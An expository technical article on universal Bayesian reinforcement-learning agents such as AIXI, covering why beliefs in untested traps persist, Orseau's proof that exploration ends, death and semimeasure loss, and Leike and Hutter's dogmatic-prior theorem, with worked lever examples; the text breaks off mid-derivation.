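# Whether Universal Bayesian Agents Recover from a Mistaken Fear of Traps

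## Universal Bayesian agents and the traps they may fear

A universal Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker. It starts with some degree of belief in every environment that a computer program could describe, updates those beliefs on evidence by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. Some of the environments the agent considers contain traps, which are actions after which reward stays low whatever the agent does next. An agent "fears" a trap when its belief in environments containing that trap is strong enough to change what it does. If the fear leads the agent to avoid the action, it never makes the observation that could prove the belief wrong.

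### The interaction cycle and the value of a policy

The setting is general reinforcement learning, as formulated in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). At each discrete time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations might be camera images, and the rewards might come from a human supervisor.

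The *history* is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far; $h_{<t}$ stands for the history before step $t$. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every history, possibly at random. The letter $\nu$ stands for any environment, $\mu$ for the true one (which the agent does not know) and $\pi$ for a policy.

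Most work on reinforcement learning assumes more than this, in particular that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike points out that video games satisfy this assumption because a player who loses starts again. General reinforcement learning drops the assumption. The next percept may depend on the entire history, and some errors may be impossible to recover from.

Because an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, the agent discounts. It attaches a weight $\gamma_k \ge 0$ to the reward at step $k$, with weights that add up to a finite total, and $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k$ is the weight still to come at step $t$. The *value* of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is the expected discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

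$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has value 0.5, whatever the discounting. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can reach after the history $h_{<t}$.

The *effective horizon* $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$, so the next $k$ steps carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ with constant $\gamma < 1$, the horizon stays the same at every step. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 459 steps. Under power discounting with $\gamma_k = k^{-2}$, it grows with the agent's age, and for the same $\varepsilon$ it is roughly 99,000 steps at step 1,000. An agent with a growing horizon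 can therefore run longer experiments as it ages before they take up much of the remaining weight.

Suppose an agent has two levers. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent has never pulled the other, which either gives 0.9 per step or makes both levers give 0 forever. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the bad case, pulling the untried lever and keeping to it has value $0.9(1-p)$, compared with 0.5 for staying with the safe lever. The agent therefore tries the new lever only if $p$ is below 4/9, or about 0.44. The discount function does not affect this comparison because a single pull determines all later rewards.

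### The universal mixture and AIXI

In the lever example the agent weighs two hypotheses. A universal agent weighs all computable ones, and for technical reasons slightly more: every environment that is *lower semicomputable*, meaning that some program can approximate its probabilities from below, ever more closely, without necessarily knowing how close it has come. A *universal prior* $w$ gives each of these environments a positive starting weight, with weights that sum to at most 1. The *universal mixture* $\xi$ is their weighted average:

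$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which it takes as input. After the history $h_{<t}$, Bayes' rule turns the starting weight of $\nu$ into

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}$$

An environment gains weight if it assigned the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned them a lower one. The agent's actions affect these weights only through the percepts that follow.

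AIXI is a policy that attains the optimal value in the universal mixture. A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by their current weights. AIXI therefore makes the same calculation as in the lever example, but over infinitely many hypotheses and plans of any length, including plans that involve experiments. Leike warns against treating the Bayes-optimal policy as one that merely exploits what it knows, since it explores whenever the expected benefit makes up for the expected loss. When AIXI leaves a lever alone, it has already accounted for what it would learn from a pull, and by its own beliefs the expected loss outweighs the value of that information.

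Those beliefs depend on the starting weights. The standard choice is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so the prior favours simple environments but excludes none. Program length depends on the programming language, which the theory represents by a universal Turing machine (UTM), a machine that can run any program. Changing the UTM alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Because this constant appears in the exponent of the weight, a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

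With enough data, the shift stops affecting pure prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. Its counterexamples include the dogmatic prior, which assigns high probability to disaster if the agent ever departs from one chosen policy.

AIXI is also incomputable, so no program can work out its actions exactly. It is a theoretical model, which Leike reads as a description of what a very capable learner might approximate, not a recommendation to build one that way. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, implemented scaled-down relatives of AIXI that run in a web browser and explore small grid mazes. He names two known flaws of the ideal agent: it explores too little, and it can perform badly under some priors. More computing power would fix neither flaw, which is much of the reason for studying the incomputable version,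 where any failure comes from the decision rule and the prior.

### Why a universal prior must contain traps

*Hell* means receiving reward 0 forever, and *heaven* means receiving reward 1 forever. A *trap* is a part of an environment that the agent cannot leave and where reward is permanently low, with hell as the extreme case. Hell and heaven each have a very short program that produces them, so both belong to the class of environments and have positive weight under every universal prior.

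Traps that depend on the agent's actions are nearly as simple. For any computable environment and any action at any point in its history, the rule "behave like this environment until the agent takes that action, then give 0 reward forever" is also computable. Its program adds only a description of the trigger and a few instructions to the original. If these take 20 bits, the new environment has at least about a millionth of the original's starting weight under the standard prior. Every computable environment, including the true one, therefore has a trapped counterpart for each action at each point. A *matched trap hypothesis* is an environment identical to the true one, except that one untried action leads to hell. A prior that excluded such hypotheses would not be universal.

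A trap is *spurious* if it exists in some hypothesis that the agent still believes possible, but not in the true environment. The agent's experience may not reveal that a trap is spurious. Leike presents a pair of environments, due to Hutter, in which the agent must choose between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before it has seen anything. In one environment, $\alpha$ leads to hell and $\beta$ to heaven; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes, in one of the two environments it loses a full unit of reward at every step from then on. Therefore no policy is safe in all computable environments, and an agent that hesitates before an untried action is not reasoning badly, even if hesitating turns out to be a mistake in its environment.

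### Prediction exposes errors that action can hide

Universal priors come from the theory of prediction, where they work very well. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by weighting all programs that could have produced it. According to a bound given by Leike, if an $n$-bit program generates an infinite binary sequence, Solomonoff's method makes at most about $1.4n$ wrong predictions in total. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 1,400 errors, after which every prediction is right. A poor choice of universal Turing machine can make the bound much larger, but it remains finite.

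The reason is that a predictor observes the sequence without affecting it. Suppose it gives high weight to the hypothesis that a run of ones will turn into zeros at position 1,000. The predictor will see the same symbol at that position whatever it guessed, and if the symbol is a one, it refutes the hypothesis.

An agent can hold beliefs of this kind too. "Hell begins at step 1,000, whatever I do" is a forecast that the agent can test by waiting. But "Hell begins if I pull the second lever" differs from its rival only in what would follow a pull, so the agent can test it only by pulling the lever, and the belief itself is the agent's reason not to.

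What does carry over from prediction is a narrower guarantee, which Leike calls on-policy value convergence. Let the agent follow any policy $\pi$ in a true environment $\mu$ that belongs to the class. Then, with probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do becomes exact in the limit. The theorem holds for every policy, including AIXI's, but it does not cover courses of action that the agent does not take. In the lever example, the agent learns that its usual lever is worth 0.5. It may keep rating the other lever at 0.1 when the true value is 0.9, because none of the forecasts it can check will turn out wrong.

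### What would count as recovery

An agent could recover from a mistaken fear of a trap in its beliefs or in its behaviour. Its beliefs recover if the weight it gives the trap falls as its history grows, and its behaviour recovers if it comes to act as though the trap were absent. For either kind of recovery, we can also ask how much reward the agent loses before it recovers or through the actions it takes to recover.

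The answers can differ for the same agent. If the agent's probability of a trap behind the second lever drops from 0.8 to 0.5, its belief has improved a great deal, but it still avoids the lever because 0.5 is above the threshold of 4/9. An agent with a rule that sometimes forces it to explore may pull the lever even though its belief in the trap is as strong as ever. The loss also depends on whether the trap is real, which the agent cannot see. If the trap is spurious, the agent loses 0.4 units of reward per step by avoiding the lever, or 4,000 undiscounted units over 10,000 steps. If the trap is real, an agent that pulls the lever to find out loses 0.5 units on every step from then on.

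For behaviour there is a standard criterion, *asymptotic optimality*, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter studied in 2011 and which Leike sets out in several strengths. Each version concerns the gap

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

between the best value attainable from the current history and the value of the agent's policy, along the history that the agent itself brings about. A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, this gap goes to zero with probability 1, so that the policy is close to optimal at every late step. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1. An intermediate-looking version, asymptotic optimality *in mean*, requires the expected gap at step $t$ to go to zero. In general it neither implies the weak version nor follows from it.

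One of Leike's examples separates the strong version from the weak one. An agent has two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, and it pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Under geometric discounting, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps, so it does not converge to zero and the agent fails the strong test in this environment. But those steps become so rare that the average gap does converge to zero. Weak optimality therefore lets an agent keep experimenting forever, provided that the experiments take up a shrinking share of its time. Some agents built to explore satisfy the weak version or the version in mean. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI satisfies none of these versions in the class of all computable environments.

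Every version compares the agent with the best it can still do from its current position, and ignores what it could have had by acting differently earlier. In the lever example, an agent that stays with the safe lever for fear of a spurious trap has a gap of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 at every step, so it fails. An agent that pulls the second lever when the trap is real has a gap of zero from then on, because the best attainable value in hell is 0 and the agent attains it. Leike and Hutter observe that a policy can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into traps, and partly for this reason they doubt that it is a good criterion of optimal behaviour.

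## Why an untested fear does not fade

### The two levers, step by step

In the two-lever example, an agent that assigns probability $p$ to the trap pulls the untried lever only if $0.9(1-p)$ exceeds the safe lever's 0.5, which requires $p$ to be below 4/9.

It might seem that a cautious agent could pull later instead. Suppose it uses the safe lever for $n$ steps and then switches. If a share $\lambda = \Gamma_{t+n}/\Gamma_t$ of the discounted weight still lies ahead at the switch, the plan has value

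$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 0.5 + \lambda \cdot 0.9(1-p).$$

The value of a delayed pull is an average of the two values already compared. When $0.9(1-p)$ is below 0.5, which means $p$ is above 4/9, every delayed pull is therefore worse than no pull at all. Tossing a coin to decide is worse for the same reason. An agent with $p$ above 4/9 stays with the safe lever and has no plan to leave it.

The remaining possibility is that $p$ falls as experience accumulates. Both hypotheses gave the reward of 0.5 from the safe lever probability 1, so Bayes' rule turns $p$ into

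$$p' = \frac{p \cdot 1}{p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 1} = p.$$

Pulling the safe lever never changes $p$, and the decision depends only on $p$, so the agent makes the same choice at every later step. An agent that starts at $p = 0.45$ therefore never pulls the second lever, while one that starts at $p = 0.44$ pulls it immediately and learns in one step whether the trap is real. If there is no trap, the first agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and the second receives 0.9.

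The true environment and its matched trap hypothesis assign the same probability to every percept the agent has seen. Evidence therefore changes their weights by the same factor, and the ratio between them keeps its starting value until the agent takes the untried action. A universal agent also has infinitely many other hypotheses, many of which lose weight as evidence contradicts them, but this does not change the ratio. Evidence can still change how probable the agent considers a trap, but only by moving weight among these other hypotheses.

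The threshold is as low as 4/9 because the loss is permanent. Suppose instead that a bad pull lost the agent only one step's reward, after which it could return to the safe lever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the pull would have value $0.9(1-p) + 0.495p$, which exceeds 0.5 for every $p$ below about 0.988. An agent 95% sure that the lever was bad would still pull it, whereas if a bad pull leads to hell, being 45% sure is enough to deter the agent.

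### What on-policy convergence leaves out

The agent's choice to keep to its safe lever is consistent with every convergence theorem. Hutter proved the original version of on-policy value convergence in 2005 (Theorem 5.36 of *Universal Artificial Intelligence*). It covers only Bayesian mixtures and gives convergence in mean, meaning that the expected error in the agent's estimate of its own policy's value goes to zero. Leike strengthened the result to convergence with probability 1 and extended it to some learners that do not average over hypotheses, such as one that trusts the single hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data.

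The theorem's proof relies on the mixture including the true environment $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$. The mixture therefore assigns every sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns it. If its forecasts kept differing from the true ones, its probability for the actual percepts would keep falling relative to the true probability and eventually violate this bound. Its forecasts of the whole future therefore merge with the true forecasts. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two forecasts differ by at most $\delta$ in the probability of any event, the values they imply also differ by at most $\delta$.

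Throughout this argument the same policy chooses the actions, both in the forecast and in the world, which is why the theorem does not extend to actions that the agent avoids. With $p = 0.6$ and a spurious trap, the two-lever agent misjudges such an action from the first step:

| Course of action | Agent's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the safe lever | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pull the untried lever and keep to it | 0.36 | 0.90 |

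The theorem concerns the first row, where the error is already zero. It would have nothing further to correct if the agent ran forever.

If a reward-maximising agent overrates an action enough to choose it, it receives lower rewards than it expected and lowers its estimate, though it also suffers any harm the action causes. This correction doesn't happen when the agent underrates an action enough to avoid it, because it never receives the rewards that would raise its estimate. Its lasting mistakes therefore tend to be pessimistic ones about actions it does not take.

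### Orseau's proof that exploration ends

In the lever example the agent fails because $p$ happens to start above 4/9. A prior spread over all computable environments does not rule out failure either. Hutter conjectured that AIXI, which uses such a prior, was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) recounts. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* by proving that AIXI can be suboptimal. He extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior, meaning any set of starting weights that only Bayes' rule then changes. Leike gives a short version of the proof from Orseau's 2013 paper on the subject.

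The proof starts from a deterministic environment $\mu$ with two actions. Action $\beta$ gives reward 1/2. Action $\alpha$ starts a detour with reward 0, after which the agent faces the same choice again. The detours get longer over time. One that starts at step $t$ lasts for the effective horizon $H_t(1/t)$, so at most a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discounted weight is left when it ends. An agent that starts a detour at step 100 can therefore expect a value of at most 0.01.

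Suppose AIXI set out on such detours infinitely often. At the start of each, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, which shrinks to zero. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of that value must also shrink to zero at those steps. But AIXI could always take $\beta$ forever instead. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and correct, its weight never falls below the starting weight $w(\mu)$, so this plan has value at least $w(\mu)/2$ in the mixture at every step. AIXI maximises value in the mixture, so it cannot keep choosing plans that it rates below $w(\mu)/2$. So the supposition is false, and after some step $t_0$ AIXI never takes $\alpha$ again.

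This is the right decision in $\mu$, but not in a second environment $\nu$, which is identical up to $t_0$ but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for $\alpha$ at every step. AIXI's actions depend only on its history, which is the same in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it keeps taking $\beta$. It forever receives 1/2 per step when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*, in which the agent eventually settles for its current strategy because it estimates that further exploration is not worthwhile.

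This argument requires only that $w(\mu)$ be positive, which holds for every universal prior by definition. A different prior or universal Turing machine may change $t_0$, and therefore the environment in which the agent fails, but some such environment always exists. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that one can choose a bad universal prior under which AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour. That fairly describes the dogmatic prior, which can hold AIXI to a chosen policy, but Orseau's theorem is stronger because it shows that no universal prior avoids the failure in every environment.

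The prior matters more when there are fewer environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) remark in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail to reach optimality even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight. The two-lever example uses such a class, with two environments. If the trap is not real, an agent whose initial belief in it is below 4/9 avoids this failure.

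Orseau's construction also contains no trap. Every detour ends, and the agent can then resume earning 1/2. The agent avoids detours because each would take up nearly all the future time it still cares about, which for a discounting agent is almost as bad as a permanent loss. According to Leike and Hutter, the underlying problem is that a discounting Bayesian agent has too little time to explore, because it must start exploiting as soon as possible. Permanent traps make this problem worse, but an agent can stop exploring too early without them.

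### Stopping for good reasons

The proof does not say how soon exploration ends, or how sure the agent must be before it gives up. A small example by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, supplies numbers. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step on; in one further hypothesis, $\nu_\infty$, it pays 0 forever. The agent gives $\nu_\infty$ a prior probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half over the possible switching steps, with

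$$w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The discount factor is 0.9, and steps count from 0.

At the first step the agent has good reason to experiment. The chance that action 1 already pays is $w(\nu_0) = 1/4$. If it does, the agent can collect 1 forever. If it does not, the agent loses one step and returns to action 0. The plan has value

$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.75 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

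against 0.5 for never trying. A Bayes-optimal agent must therefore explore early in its life.

Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This refutes every hypothesis with a switch at or before step 100. The hypotheses with a later switch had a combined prior weight of 1/204, and after renormalising, the belief in $\nu_\infty$ stands at 102/103. Trying action 1 once more has value at most

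$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1 \approx 0.455,$$

even on the generous assumption that any switch still to come has already happened. That is less than 0.5, so the agent stays with action 0.

Further steps of action 0 leave the belief at 102/103, because every hypothesis gives that action the same reward. As time passes, any switch is more likely to have happened already, but the chance that a new attempt would succeed never rises above 1/103. It would have to exceed 1/11 for an attempt to be worth the lost reward. The agent can reach this point before step 100. By the same arithmetic, a single failed attempt at step 9 leaves at most a 1/12 chance of a later switch, which is already too low. If the true switch is at step 10, the agent forgoes half a unit of reward per step for the rest of its life.

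The agent made no obvious mistake. Its prior was not extreme, it tested the doubtful action, and it drew the correct conclusion from the result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the general pattern favourably: unlike agents that receive a bonus for novelty, AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. In the example, though, "certain enough" means that the expected loss from another test outweighs the expected benefit. The agent then has no reason to keep checking its belief, even though the belief may still be false.

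Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when exploration can destroy it. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous. His caution was sensible, but it also guaranteed that his doubt would not change.

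### Fears about the path the agent follows

An agent can continually test a fear of what will happen on its present course by staying on that course. The clearest case is the fear of death, which enters the theory through a technical feature of the universal mixture. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output after a while, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all in advance. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the missing 0.03 is the *semimeasure loss*. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may be less than 1.

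Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. Death here means that the agent receives no further percepts. They prove that, for a value-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, death is therefore equivalent to hell. If rewards instead run from −1 to 0, the implicit reward of 0 is the best possible, and an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will choose certain death whenever it can.

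Their results on belief concern an agent that does not know its environment. If the true environment is safe, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it follows goes to zero with probability 1. More surprisingly, the same happens if the true environment is dangerous. Let $\mu$ be an environment with some chance of death and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ its safe counterpart, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but with probabilities that sum to 1. Whenever the agent survives a step that was risky under $\mu$, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ gains weight relative to $\mu$. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for $\mu$, and the agent never observes its own death.

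Suppose that every step carries a 1% chance of death, whatever the agent does, and that the agent starts with equal belief in the dangerous environment and its safe counterpart. After it survives 100 steps, the ratio of its belief in the dangerous environment to its belief in the safe one is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so its belief in danger is about 27%. After 500 steps it is below 1%, though only about one agent in 150 would live that long. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, because the agent sees only the histories in which it is still alive. They prove that for AIXI, with its standard prior, the estimated chance of death along its path goes to zero even when the danger is real and constant.

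The agent therefore loses its fear of dangers along its path too readily, but it never loses its fear of an action it doesn't take. The paper's second example combines both cases in one environment, where one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, which means certain death. AIXI never jumps. No probability is missing along the path it follows, so the dangerous environment and a safe one fit its experience equally well, and their relative weights stay fixed. In the paper's words, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." The fear is correct here and the agent does well to keep it, but its beliefs would have followed the same course if the cliff had been harmless.

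### Missing probability as ignorance

The missing probability need not be interpreted as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a real chance of death. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses yield no further predictions. They propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. The mixture then represents a *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution that can be formed by dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

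An agent with a set of distributions, called a credal set, needs a rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a form of expectation for probabilities that need not be additive. In this setting it equals the lowest expected value over the credal set, so an agent that maximises it plans for the worst distribution in the set. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 at every step, which is the value assigned to death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet calculation and the one that assumes death give every policy the same value. So when rewards lie between 0 and 1, including 0, an agent that does not know what follows an action avoids it exactly as much as one that expects to die.

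The agreement breaks down if 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that they call perilous, action 1 pays 1 safely, while action 2 pays 2 but carries a one-half chance at each step that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and steps counted from 1, always taking action 1 has value 1, and under the death reading always taking action 2 has value 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives action 2 more than this, since the lowest reward on offer is 1. Completing the sum gives

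$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\Big(2 \cdot 2^{-t} + 1 \cdot (1 - 2^{-t})\Big) = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

An agent that equates missing probability with death avoids action 2, but one that assumes the worst possible reward takes it.

Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. One alternative, which goes back to Solomonoff, is roughly to ignore hypotheses that have stopped predicting and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. If all of an agent's doubt about an untried lever were missing probability, this rule would remove the doubt, and the agent would pull the lever.

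Changing whether missing probability stands for death or ignorance would not help with a matched trap hypothesis. A program that responds to a certain action with reward 0 forever never stops predicting, so it leaves no missing probability to reinterpret. The trap in the two-lever example is of this kind, so its threshold stays at 4/9 under either interpretation.

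## The dogmatic prior

Orseau proved that, for a given agent, there is an environment in which it stops exploring too soon. Leike and Hutter instead started with any policy, however foolish, and found a universal prior under which AIXI follows it. The true environment hardly matters, as long as the policy earns some reward there. They called this the dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology".

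### The theorem and its construction

Theorem 7 of the paper states that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which $\pi(h)$, the action that $\pi$ picks next, is the only optimal action after every history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout and $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$. Here $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is what an agent with the old mixture $\xi$ would expect to earn by continuing with $\pi$. An AIXI built on $\xi'$ must therefore take this action after any such history.

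The proof adds one environment, $\nu$, to the old mixture. As long as every action agrees with $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. At the first action that $\pi$ would not have taken, it returns observation 0 and reward 0, and it repeats that percept forever. If $k$ is the step of the first departure, then

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \begin{cases} \xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) & \text{if the agent has not departed by step } t,\\ \xi(e_{<k} \,\|\, a_{<k}) & \text{if } k \le t \text{ and } e_k = \dots = e_t = (0,0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

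A universal prior covers this environment because a program can approximate $\xi$ from below and, since $\pi$ is computable, check whether each action follows $\pi$.

The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The dogmatic prior is still universal. Every environment keeps $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight, so all the weights are still positive, and they still sum to at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an environment that had a weight of one in a million now has one in 200 million. The construction relies on the fact that the definition of a universal prior allows any positive weight, however small.

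### The proof

The agent's belief in $\nu$ does not change while it follows $\pi$. Along such a history, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels out, so for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the agent gives $\nu$ about 99% of its belief and the old mixture about 1%, whether it has taken one step or a million.

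$\nu$ behaves like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so continuing with $\pi$ has the same value in both. Its value in $\xi'$, the average of $\nu$ and $\xi$, is therefore also $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, which is above $\varepsilon$ by assumption. The best plan that begins with $\pi(h)$ has at least this value in $\xi'$.

Now let $\beta$ be any other action. In $\nu$ it earns nothing, at that step or later, so its whole value must come from the old mixture. The old mixture holds a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the agent's belief, and no plan has a value above 1. Hence

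$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(h\beta) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.0099, while obeying it is worth more than 0.01. The agent therefore obeys, so its next history is also consistent with $\pi$. The same argument applies at each later step as long as $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ stays above $\varepsilon$.

In the two-lever example, an agent whose old belief in the trap is 0.1 values a pull of the untried lever at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The safe lever is worth 0.5, so the agent pulls the untried one at once. Adding the environment $\nu$ for the policy "always use the safe lever", with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, raises the agent's belief in a trap to about 99.1% and lowers the value of a pull to about 0.008.

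| $\varepsilon$ | Belief in $\nu$ | Upper limit on the value of departing | Value of a pull in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 0.0909 | 0.074 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.0099 | 0.0080 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |

A much weaker dogma would also deter this agent. If the agent gave $\nu$ a share $x$ of its belief, a pull would be worth $0.81(1-x)$, which is less than 0.5 when $x$ is above about 0.38. The theorem requires a share close to 1 because it must hold for every policy worth more than $\varepsilon$, including policies that earn almost nothing.

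### Why experience does not refute the dogma

It matters that $\nu$ copies the whole mixture. A cruder prior could put nearly all its weight on one definite environment, in which action 0 gives a reward of exactly 0.01 per step and any other action leads to hell. An agent with this prior also starts by choosing action 0, but each time it does, it tests the prediction that the reward will be 0.01. If action 0 actually gives a reward of 0.3, the first reward refutes the environment, and the hell in it no longer deters the agent. The agent's fear lasts only if the true reward for action 0 happens to be exactly 0.01 at every step.

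The environment $\nu$ is an average of the trapped counterparts of all environments, with the same weights as in $\xi$, so it involves no such separate forecast. In each counterpart, any departure from $\pi$ triggers the trap. Each counterpart therefore starts in $\xi'$ with $1/\varepsilon$ times the weight of its original, or 100 times for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. As with any matched trap hypothesis, this ratio doesn't change while the agent obeys $\pi$. Whoever chooses the prior does not need to know the true environment.

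Suppose that $\pi$ is the policy of printing the same foolish sentence forever. A dogmatic AIXI that follows $\pi$ can learn as much about its world as an ordinary AIXI could while printing that sentence. It may learn to predict the weather, or the remarks of people who read its output, very accurately. None of this learning contradicts the belief that printing a different sentence would lead to hell. Eventually, the agent gives high weight to an accurate description of its world plus a trap, and about a hundredth of that weight to the same description without the trap.

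### One correct bit in three

A dogmatic AIXI can fail even at sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter consider an environment that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one. A policy that predicts every third bit correctly averages a reward of 1/3 per step. With a prior dogmatic about this policy, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while a predictor that tosses a coin gets half.

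Suppose the sequence repeats 0, 1, 1 forever, the policy is "always announce 0", and the agent sees each bit after its announcement. The agent soon learns the pattern and becomes nearly certain of each next bit. It still announces 0 every time because it expects that announcing 1 would lead to hell. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of this policy varies between 0.330 and 0.337, depending on the position in the pattern. This is far above a threshold of 0.01 but well below 1, the value of always announcing the correct bit.

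Solomonoff's error bound still holds here. It limits the errors in the forecasts, and those errors are finite in number. The announcements are actions, and the bound does not cover whether an agent acts on its forecasts.

The same construction works on simpler problems. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown average payoffs, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any lever with a nonzero expected reward. In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, it can keep AIXI in any loop with nonzero expected reward. Non-universal agents can be vulnerable too. Leike and Hutter note that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to actions is vulnerable if its prior can be reweighted freely, though a notable exception is an agent in an ergodic Markov decision process whose horizon grows without limit.

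### When the agent breaks free

The guarantee no longer holds when the old mixture's estimate of the policy's value, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, falls to $\varepsilon$ or below. Leike and Hutter explain that the agent then has little to lose by departing from the policy. But the theorem does not imply that it departs immediately, and the quantities in the proof give a sharper condition.

After a departure, the environment $\nu$ contributes nothing, so departing by action $\beta$ is worth exactly $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}V^{*}_{\xi}(h\beta)$. Obeying is worth at least $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. The agent can therefore prefer to depart only if

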